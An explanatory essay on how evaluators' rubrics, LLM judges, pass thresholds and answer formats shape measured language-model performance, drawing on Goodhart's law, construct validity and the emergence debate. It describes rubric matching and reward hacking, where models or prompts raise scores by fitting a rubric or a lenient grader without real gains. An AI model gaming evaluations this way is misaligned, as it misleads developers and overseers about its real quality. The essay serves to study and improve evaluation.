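# How the evaluator's choice of criteria shapes measured LLM performance

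## How a score is made, and how it can part from quality

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on huge collections of human writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers, customers and regulators all want to know how good a given model is at some job, and they usually measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the responses. AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the same as ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and don't really care how it performs on a particular mathematics benchmark.

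The target quality is what the evaluator wants to know about, such as whether medical answers are correct and useful. Nobody observes it directly; people observe a score instead. The score depends on the model's answers, which qualities the evaluator decided to count, how much each one counted, and who or what did the grading. These decisions matter much more once someone starts adjusting a model or its instructions to raise the score. The score can then rise while the answers get no better, or get worse.

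### From prompt to number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for back pain while on tablets for high blood pressure. The text that goes into the model, called the prompt, usually contains the developer's standing instructions followed by the user's question. The instructions might tell the model to be concise or to mention every relevant risk. The model returns an answer of perhaps two paragraphs.

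If this were a multiple-choice exam, a simple program could compare the chosen letter with the key. Free-text advice has no key. The evaluator therefore writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, and a grader marks every criterion as met or not met. The grader may be a doctor. With thousands of answers to mark it is more often a second language model, an LLM judge, which receives the question, the answer and the criteria along with instructions for marking them. For the ibuprofen question the marked rubric might look like this:

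| Criterion | Label | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 | met |
| Names an alternative, such as paracetamol | Important | 0.7 | not met |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | Optional | 0.3 | met |
| Avoids telling the user to stop the prescribed tablets | Pitfall | 0.9 | met |

The criteria are invented, but the labels and weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who had a language model write between 7 and 20 such items for each of thousands of medical and scientific prompts. Their formula for turning the verdicts into a score is a weighted average:

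S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of criteria in the rubric, and w_k is the weight of criterion k. The grader's verdict, s_k, is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not, though some evaluators allow fractions in between. The top line adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met, and the bottom line adds up all the weights, so S runs from 0 to 1. The ibuprofen answer earns 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2 out of a possible 2.9, or about 0.76.

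Dividing by the total weight makes the score for a prompt with seven criteria comparable to the score for one with twenty. The harness, the software that sends out the prompts and collects the results, then typically averages S over all prompts to get the number people quote.

An empty answer can earn points under this formula. It doesn't tell the user to stop the tablets, so a grader who applies the fourth criterion literally would give it 0.9 out of 2.9, or 0.31. The same thing can happen with the version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which gives undesirable properties negative weights and awards an answer the size of the weight when the grader finds the property absent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The evaluator then doesn't have to tune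 weights by hand, but nobody can see how the judge weighs the criteria.

The rubric above also has no criterion for length. If the model had surrounded the same three points with two pages of background, a careful grader would still have given it 0.76. A rubric can count, underweight or omit any dimension of quality, such as length, accuracy or coverage.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the general problem after central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

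Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark as a half-joking aside. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography credits one of his papers for that conference with the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart (1984), a reprint of the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described Britain's experience with its new monetary policy after 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

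The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, she was speaking of examination performance. This is close to LLM evaluation, since a benchmark is an examination for models.

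Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest variant. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. A developer who tries forty wordings of a prompt and keeps the top scorer has probably kept one whose score was partly luck. If real quality and luck vary equally across the forty, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the winner is still likely to be better than a wording picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates the effect with basketball players drafted on height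 alone, suggests that this variant is the easiest to counter, because an evaluator can use Bayesian statistics to discount the score for noise.

*Extremal* Goodhart is harder to anticipate. The relationship between score and quality holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Among ordinary medical answers, those that cover more points may well be better. But a model pushed to cover every conceivable point produces a list so long that the patient can't find the one warning that matters.

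In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention changes the measure without changing what made it correlate with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. Telling a model to write more then makes its answers longer without making them more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A company does much the same when it trains its model on leaked test questions to climb a ranking.

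In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or how often very large gaps occur. The highest scores still come mostly from good answers if such gaps are extremely rare, but with a long tail they come mostly from answers whose scores far exceed their quality, and pushing for higher scores then favors those answers. For a rubric, the practical concern is whether some style of answer scores much higher than it deserves, and whether tuning is likely to find that style.

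### A score that rises while quality falls

An answer's score and its quality can move in opposite directions even when the grader makes no mistakes. In this example, quality depends on three dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the true weights in practice, but the example assumes them so that both score and quality can be computed. The evaluator's rubric counts only two of the dimensions and weights coverage heavily. A developer notices this and adds an instruction to be comprehensive.

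| Dimension | True weight | Rubric weight | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coverage | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The old answer's rubric score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, and the new answer's is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86. This would look like a large improvement on a leaderboard, but quality fell slightly, from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.71 to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.68.

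The new answer's extra coverage adds 0.12 to quality, but its lower accuracy takes away 0.05 and its lost brevity takes away 0.10, for a net loss of 0.03. Under the rubric, the extra coverage adds 0.32 to the score, the lower accuracy takes away only 0.02, and the lost brevity has no effect.

The rubric here has bad weights and a missing dimension. If the two counted dimensions are weighted in their true proportion of five to three, the score still rises, from about 0.69 to 0.78, when it should fall. So the missing dimension alone is enough to move the score in the wrong direction, and the bad weights make the false gain much larger.

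The score of 0.86 also doesn't show that the change was a bad idea. If the new answer had been a little more concise, with a brevity of 0.6, its quality would have been 0.74, higher than the old answer's, and its rubric score would still have been 0.86.

### Three sources of a measured gain

Call the rise in score after some change the measured gain. Part of it may be better work. Another part may come from the rubric, which rewards the wrong mixture of things or omits something important. The rest may come from the grader, who gives credit that the answer hasn't earned. Written as a sum:

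measured gain = change in quality + effect of the rubric + effect of the grader

In the example above, the gain of 0.30 consists of −0.03 from quality and +0.33 from the rubric. If the grader slightly overrates the new answer's coverage, scoring it 0.95 instead of 0.90, the answer's overall score rises to 0.90 and the measured gain to 0.34. The grader's error accounts for 0.04 of that gain.

Since target quality is unobservable, no evaluator can calculate these terms exactly. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate them by comparison. They keep the answers and the rubric fixed and replace the grader with a panel of three leading models from different families. When the first grader marks a criterion as met and the panel rejects it, they record a "verifier failure", or over-crediting. To estimate the rubric's share, they ask strong graders which of two answers is better overall, without showing them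 the rubric. If graders with the rubric prefer one answer and graders without it prefer the other, the rubric probably leaves out something that matters. Both comparisons rely on other language models, which have faults of their own, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth.

The grader can account for a large share of the error in a score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, disagreed with the panel's majority view on about 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones, mostly by being too generous. In science it wrongly marked 19.8% of criteria as met and only 4.4% as unmet. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, concludes more generally that rubric judges err mostly by accepting answers that don't meet the criteria. For example, if the ibuprofen answer had told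 the user to ask a pharmacist about other painkillers, a lax judge might have accepted that as naming an alternative, which would have raised the score from 0.76 to 1.00.

If a generous grader over-credits the old and new answers by the same amount, both scores rise but the difference between them doesn't change. The grader can create a false gain when the change being tested also changes how often it errs. An instruction to touch on every topic may do this, because an answer that mentions more topics gives a generous grader more chances to award undeserved credit.

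Rubric matching is a measured gain that comes from fitting the rubric or the grader, without a corresponding gain in target quality. It usually requires no intent to deceive, although researchers often call it reward hacking or gaming. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of forty prompts wants a good prompt and doesn't know which part of its score is luck. A writer who supplies everything on the rubric is following instructions. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores can also produce rubric matching, even if the model has no plan to fool a grader and no concept of one. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored well, and an undeserved 0.9 has the same effect as a deserved one.

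Only one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, the adversarial one, requires a party with conflicting aims. A search for bad intentions, such as reading the developer's notes or the model's reasoning for signs of cheating, can therefore find nothing even when half of a measured gain is spurious.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with a version of this difficulty for decades, because intelligence and depression are as hard to observe directly as the quality of a chatbot's advice. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, explains that a model that does well on a valid test of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant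 or even misleading.

Scores on a test should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent evidence) and agree less with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant evidence). For example, a rubric for medical answers should rank models in much the same order as a second, independent measure of medical correctness. If its ranking follows word count more closely than it follows that second measure, the rubric partly measures length.

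Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this sort on 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks that shared a label such as "reasoning" or "knowledge" often agreed no better with each other than with benchmarks under a different label. Safety benchmarks with the same label frequently agreed only weakly. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A developer who improves that score may have improved the model's reasoning without reducing its bias. Desai and colleagues caution that two tests can also disagree because their designers understood "reasoning" differently, each in a defensible way.

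A more direct check compares test scores with performance on the job. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from American medical licensing exams, and matched each to ten real patient cases that required the same knowledge. GPT-4, by now an old model, answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 answered 54% of the exam questions correctly and 48% of the cases. The comparison isn't clean, because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but anyone choosing between the two by exam score would still have picked the one that did worse on the real cases.

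Evidence that a measure is valid can also go out of date. The central banks of the 1970s had good evidence for their chosen measures of money, but it came from the years before those measures became targets. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a classroom version, in which students take two tests whose scores are correlated and a teacher then starts drilling general test-taking skills. The scores may well improve, but the correlation is likely to weaken, because the drilling has changed one of the things that made the same students do well on both tests. An evaluator who validated a rubric on last year's models has the same problem once developers have spent a year tuning to it.

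## Choosing what counts: criteria, thresholds and answer formats

An evaluator's choice of criteria can change a result before anyone tunes a model or prompt to the score. The same answers can make a model look knowledgeable or ignorant, depending on how many must be correct and what form a correct answer must take.

### One hundred tries at each question

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the right field answer about 65% correctly, and skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. Evaluators often ask a model each question once, but Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models, each question 100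 times for each version of the prompt. This gave them 19,800 answers per model for each version.

Meincke and colleagues had 100 answers to each of 198 questions, so they had to define what counted as getting a question right. They used three standards. The strict standard required all 100 answers to be correct, for uses where no error is tolerable. A looser one required at least 90. The majority standard required at least 51, which suits a user who asks several times and takes the most common answer. A model's score was the share of questions it passed, which they compared with 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options.

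| Correct answers required out of 100 | GPT-4o's lead over guessing | GPT-4o-mini's lead over guessing | GPT-4o's gain from a format instruction | GPT-4o-mini's gain from a format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 8.6* | 12.1* |
| 90 | 11.1* | 7.6 | 5.6 | 10.1* |
| 51 | 21.7* | 14.1* | 1.5 | −1.5 |

All figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The leads over guessing were measured with the usual GPQA prompt, which specifies the answer format.

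On the same 19,800 answers, GPT-4o beat guessing by 21.7 points under the majority standard and by 5.1 points under the strict standard. The strict result has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 13.1, so that lead could be due to chance. Depending on which result they saw, a buyer might think the model knew a fair amount of graduate science or none.

Computer scientists often use even looser standards. Under pass@100, one correct answer in 100 tries is enough, so random guessing would pass practically every multiple-choice question. Another standard scores only the model's most common answer, so 26 correct answers out of 100 can be enough if the other 74 are spread evenly over the wrong options.

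The 25% figure for guessing assumes a guesser who picks one letter per question and repeats it on every try. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have about a one in 50 million chance of getting 51 or more of the 100 tries right on a given question, and a far smaller chance of getting all 100. Repeating one letter is a reasonable comparison for the setting that Meincke and colleagues used, which makes the model choose its likeliest next word each time. But without the format instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored about 8 points below this guesser under the strict standard, a significant difference. It scored lower because its answers varied from try to try, which doesn't mean it knew less than a guesser.

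Both models are old, so the scores in the table are weak evidence of what current models know. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that OpenAI's later model o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. But evaluators still have to choose a standard for any model that is usually but not always right.

### Why the same instruction helped under only one standard

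The usual GPQA prompt ends by telling the model to write "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. Meincke and colleagues also tested the prompt without that instruction. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 12.1 points higher under the strict standard and 1.5 points lower under the majority standard, though the 1.5-point drop is indistinguishable from no effect.

These results are compatible because this kind of score changes only when a question crosses the pass mark. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 97 times out of 100 without the instruction and 100 times with it. The question goes from fail to pass under the strict standard, but it passes either way under the majority standard. A different prompt might raise the number of correct answers from 40 to 60, which would improve the score under the majority standard but not under the strict one.

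The strict standard is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when accuracy is already high. If the model is right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it gets all 100 right with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 37% when p is 0.99 and 90% when p is 0.999. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points on each try more than doubles the strict score, while the majority score stays at practically 100%.

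So whether the instruction helps depends on how the user will use the answers. Someone who will ask once and act on the reply would learn most from the plain average over all tries, which neither standard gives.

It's also unclear what the instruction changed. It may have made the model's choices more consistent, or it may have made the replies easier for the scoring software to read, and either explanation fits the table. Meincke and colleagues don't explain how they extracted a letter from free-form replies. If the software misread 2% of replies at random, a question that the model always answered correctly would still fail the strict standard 87% of the time, while the majority score would hardly change.

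Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Averaged over all 198 questions, the wording made little difference to GPT-4o's performance. But on one question the success rate moved by 61 points, and on another it moved by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the extremes among the 198 questions, but they mean that an evaluator with a small or unlucky selection could find that politeness helps, or that it hurts. A developer trying to improve a prompt would be optimizing it for whatever standard and questions the evaluator had picked.

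### A smooth improvement that looks like a jump

Pass marks are also central to a long argument about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti and colleagues describe a well-known case, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The possibility of such jumps worried safety researchers in particular, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

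In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum is normally right or wrong as a whole. If the answer has L digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, then

probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

The formula assumes that errors on different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but they found that the formula roughly matched the published curves.

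Suppose an evaluator tests five hypothetical models of increasing size on sums with five-digit answers. The evaluator gives each model 100 tries and says it "can add" if at least 51 answers are entirely correct.

| Model | Chance that each digit is right | Average digits right out of 5 | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of passing the 51-of-100 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0% |
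| B | 60% | 3.0 | 8% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 3.5 | 17% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 4.0 | 33% | under 0.1% |
| E | 90% | 4.5 | 59% | 96% |

Each model gets half a digit more right than the one before, so the number of correct digits rises in a straight line. If the whole answer must be correct, scores rise slowly at first and then faster. If a model must also get 51 of 100 answers right to pass, the result jumps from fail to pass. An evaluator who saw only the pass-or-fail results for models A to D would have no reason to expect model E to pass.

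The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version. Suppose a hidden score z grows steadily with model size s, for instance as z = a log s + b, and the benchmark records 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The recorded result flips from 0 to 1 at one size, even though z has no break there.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. When they required an exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they counted how many characters were wrong, the same answers showed a fairly smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions, and small models that had seemed unable to do the task did slightly better than chance. On a test of 100 questions the lowest score above zero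 is 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on it appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade of 1 or 0. This figure is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sufficiently harsh metric.

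Berti and colleagues think the case is weaker than it looks. Counting wrong characters treats 2724 as a near miss for 9724, although it is off by 7,000. Some of the smoothness comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to almost 100% looks modest. They also object to the cutoff of 100 for calling a result emergent in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. The score is the total range of results divided by the size of a typical step between models, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 (85/10). This last objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which is based on abilities that researchers had labeled by hand.

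### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The main experimental reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by training loss instead of size. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were the English exam collection MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school math problems.

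Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam collections with measures that have no pass mark. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also began to climb only below a loss of about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Brier scores improved before the threshold because models became less confident in their wrong guesses. But giving each of four options 25%, which is chance level, yields a score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and no model did better than that until the loss had fallen below the threshold.

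Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat for a long stretch, then climbed gradually below the threshold. This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always reveal steady progress, but weaker evidence for sudden leaps. Extrapolating from the flat stretch would still have failed to predict the climb.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason for some of the disagreement. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of very small models per size, which differed only in their random starting point, and tested them on sums longer than any in their training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that mostly hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher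 who trained only one per size might see a sudden breakthrough or a steady trend, depending on luck. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how abilities develop during training in small public models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starting points for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the model's probability for the correct next word stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from run to run, though the jump usually came earlier in larger models. A raw probability has no pass mark, so the scoring can't have created this jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to changes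 in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words affect the next one. Copying the later attention patterns into the earlier saved model recovered most of the ability. These models are tiny by current standards, and each task consisted of a single prompt, so the jumps may be sharper than they would be on a broad test.

Other evidence points toward gradual change. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because an average over thousands of models could easily hide jumps in individual ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, adds that a sharp change in overall performance can come from many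 components that each improve gradually.

As of 2026, both of the original positions look partly right. Strict metrics produced many of the reported jumps, but some abilities appear abruptly under any reasonable metric. An evaluator who sees a jump should rescore the same answers with partial credit and, where possible, retrain the model from a different starting point.

Partial credit isn't always the better measure. An accountant can't use a total with four correct digits out of five. If the whole answer has to be right, exact match measures what the user needs, and the abrupt change in scores in the table above reflects a real difference in usefulness, though it isn't evidence that anything sudden happened inside model E.

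### Correct answers in the wrong format

Before software can compare an answer with the answer key, it has to find the answer in the reply. A simple program that searches for "The correct answer is (C)" may find nothing if the model writes "It must be C, because the other three violate conservation of energy", and mark the reply wrong.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows this kind of failure clearly. They randomly reset the final layers of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups on MMLU. One group scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more, and the other scored close to 0%.

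A model that knows nothing should still score about 25% by naming letters at random. The copies near 0% weren't producing valid letters, so their scores didn't measure their knowledge. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or above. The extra practice first taught the copies to answer in the expected form.

Format failures can also hide a difference between models. Suppose model A knows the answers to 80% of the questions but follows the required format only 60% of the time, while model B knows 60% of the answers and follows the format 80% of the time. If knowledge and format are independent, both score 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If a clearer instruction then gets both models to follow the format 95% of the time, model A rises to 76% and model B to 57%. The 19-point gap between these scores is close to the 20-point gap in knowledge,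 and model A's score has risen 28 points with no change in what it knows.

Format is sometimes part of the task. When another program will read the model's output, even a correct reply is useless if that program can't read it. The evaluator has to decide whether to count that as a failure, and ideally should report it separately. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmark articles, recommends testing separately how well models follow a format and allowing retries, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. It also recommends checking the software that extracts the answers. The same check is needed when a second language model does the extraction, since it can introduce its own biases. The review found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, a strict notation for data, and it warns that complicated instructions can disproportionately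 hurt weaker models.

### How often benchmark designers explain their choices

An evaluator can hardly justify a standard or a format without first saying what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 78.2% defined the quality being measured. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the quality, such as "harmlessness", had several possible definitions or no clear one. About four in ten articles therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

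If a contested definition is stated, readers can at least disagree with it. A single score that combines several abilities is harder to interpret. In the review, 61.2% of the definitions described a quality made up of parts, such as an "agentic" ability that includes recognizing what the user wants and producing structured output. The review recommends measuring such parts separately, since a total doesn't show which of them improved.

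The choice of questions matters as much as the definition. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on readily available data, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. The review gives the example of a math exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

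For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match at least some of the time, and 40.7% used nothing else. About 21% gave partial credit for some answers. Exact match is easy to run and leaves little room for argument about individual answers. But this kind of all-or-nothing scoring produces many of the apparent jumps in performance, and exact match is the most vulnerable to format failures.

Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious omission on a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions and therefore a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction for a score near 50%. Asking each question 100 times doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the small number of questions. Under the majority standard, GPT-4o scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, which would look like a clear win in a table of scores alone,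 but Meincke and colleagues could not rule out chance.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also excludes anything that AI companies published outside those conferences and everything since 2024. Even so, 16% is so low that the reviewers' disagreements are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

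### Opposite conclusions from the same progress

The choice of metric can decide an evaluation's conclusion even when the evaluator has defined the quality being measured, sampled the questions well and reported the margin of error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a question that matters a great deal to governments, whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the richest ones.

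In one thought experiment, two software engineers use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. The other wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible at a tolerable risk of failure. For the first engineer, the success rate can't exceed 100%, so once cheap models are nearly perfect, expensive ones can improve little on them. The second engineer's measure has no such ceiling, because a better model can always work for longer.

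The arithmetic is simple if a task consists of n steps, each with the same independent chance ε of going wrong. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task that it completes with probability q therefore has about

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps. Suppose that a cheap model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% over some period, while an expensive model's falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. These error rates are invented.

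| Measure | Cheap model | Expensive model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, before | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, after | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.0 point |
| Longest task at 50% success, before | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task at 50% success, after | 693 steps | 69,314 steps | 68,621 steps |

The cheap model has nearly caught up when measured by success rate, but has fallen far behind when measured by task length. Both calculations are correct and use the same error rates.

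Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version. If performance never falls as computing power grows, and the metric has an upper limit, then the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even if the richer one's computing power grows exponentially faster. Without an upper limit, the gap usually persists unless the metric grows extremely slowly. The proof concerns the very long run, so the richer developer can pull ahead for years before the gap starts to close. Fogelson and colleagues don't predict when that would happen.

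The choice between a continuous scale and a threshold affects policy. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to a rival country can sustain a lead in abilities where more is always better. Where a fixed level is enough, the restrictions only delay the rival, and other developers will eventually reach that level too. A fixed level may be enough for some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure.

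A safety benchmark that measures only how often models misbehave can mislead in a similar way, because more capable models may do more damage when they misbehave. If the share of test cases in which a model misbehaves is ε after t years, and the damage per case grows by a factor r each year, the expected harm is ε × rᵗ. This can rise even as ε falls and the benchmark score improves.

An evaluator can't choose among these numbers on mathematical grounds. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric "necessarily implies a point of view on how AI capabilities matter", and they want analysts to treat it as a substantive decision. The engineer who checks every few hours needs a different number from the one who goes home for the weekend, so a benchmark's developers favor one use over the other when they publish only one number.

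## Prompts that raise the score

A developer can raise a model's score by rewriting the prompt, without changing the model. This is quick and cheap, so most people who build products on language models try it first. Whether the answers also improve depends on what information the new prompt gives the model.

### Three kinds of information in a prompt

The earlier answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets scored 0.76 because it didn't name another painkiller. A developer who wants a higher score could add any of the following to the prompt.

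| What the addition conveys | Sample text |
|---|---|
| What the user wants | The user is 70, needs help tonight and is reading on a phone. Say first whether the medicine is safe to take and what to do instead. |
| What the rubric contains | Explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, name an alternative such as paracetamol, mention the risk to the kidneys, and don't tell the user to stop the prescribed tablets. |
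| What the grader likes to see | Use headings and bold type, put a numbered reference after every sentence, and sound confident. |

A model told about the user might reply that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so the user should take paracetamol tonight and keep taking the prescribed tablets. This answer meets three of the four criteria and scores 2.6 out of 2.9, or about 0.90. It loses 0.10 for not mentioning the kidneys, but that omission hardly matters to someone who has just been told not to take the ibuprofen.

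The prompt in the middle row is the rubric rewritten as instructions. With it, almost any model would score 1.00 and give a good answer. But these instructions wouldn't help with the next question, which might be about hay fever tablets and driving. The description of the user would still help with that question.

In the last row, only the answer's presentation changes. The rubric has no criterion for presentation, so a perfect grader would still award 0.76, and any higher score would be a grading error.

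The three overlap in practice, since headings can help a reader and a good rubric lists things that users want. Changing the evaluator is one way to tell them apart. Information about the user should keep helping under any sensible rubric. A copy of the rubric helps with any competent grader that uses the same rubric. Formatting that appeals to one grader may not raise the score another gives.

### Showing a model its rubric

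In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's score rises when the prompt includes the rubric. They gave four small open models medical and scientific questions, first without a rubric and then with each question's own rubric. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Medicine, question only | Medicine, with rubric | Science, question only | Science, with rubric |
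|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
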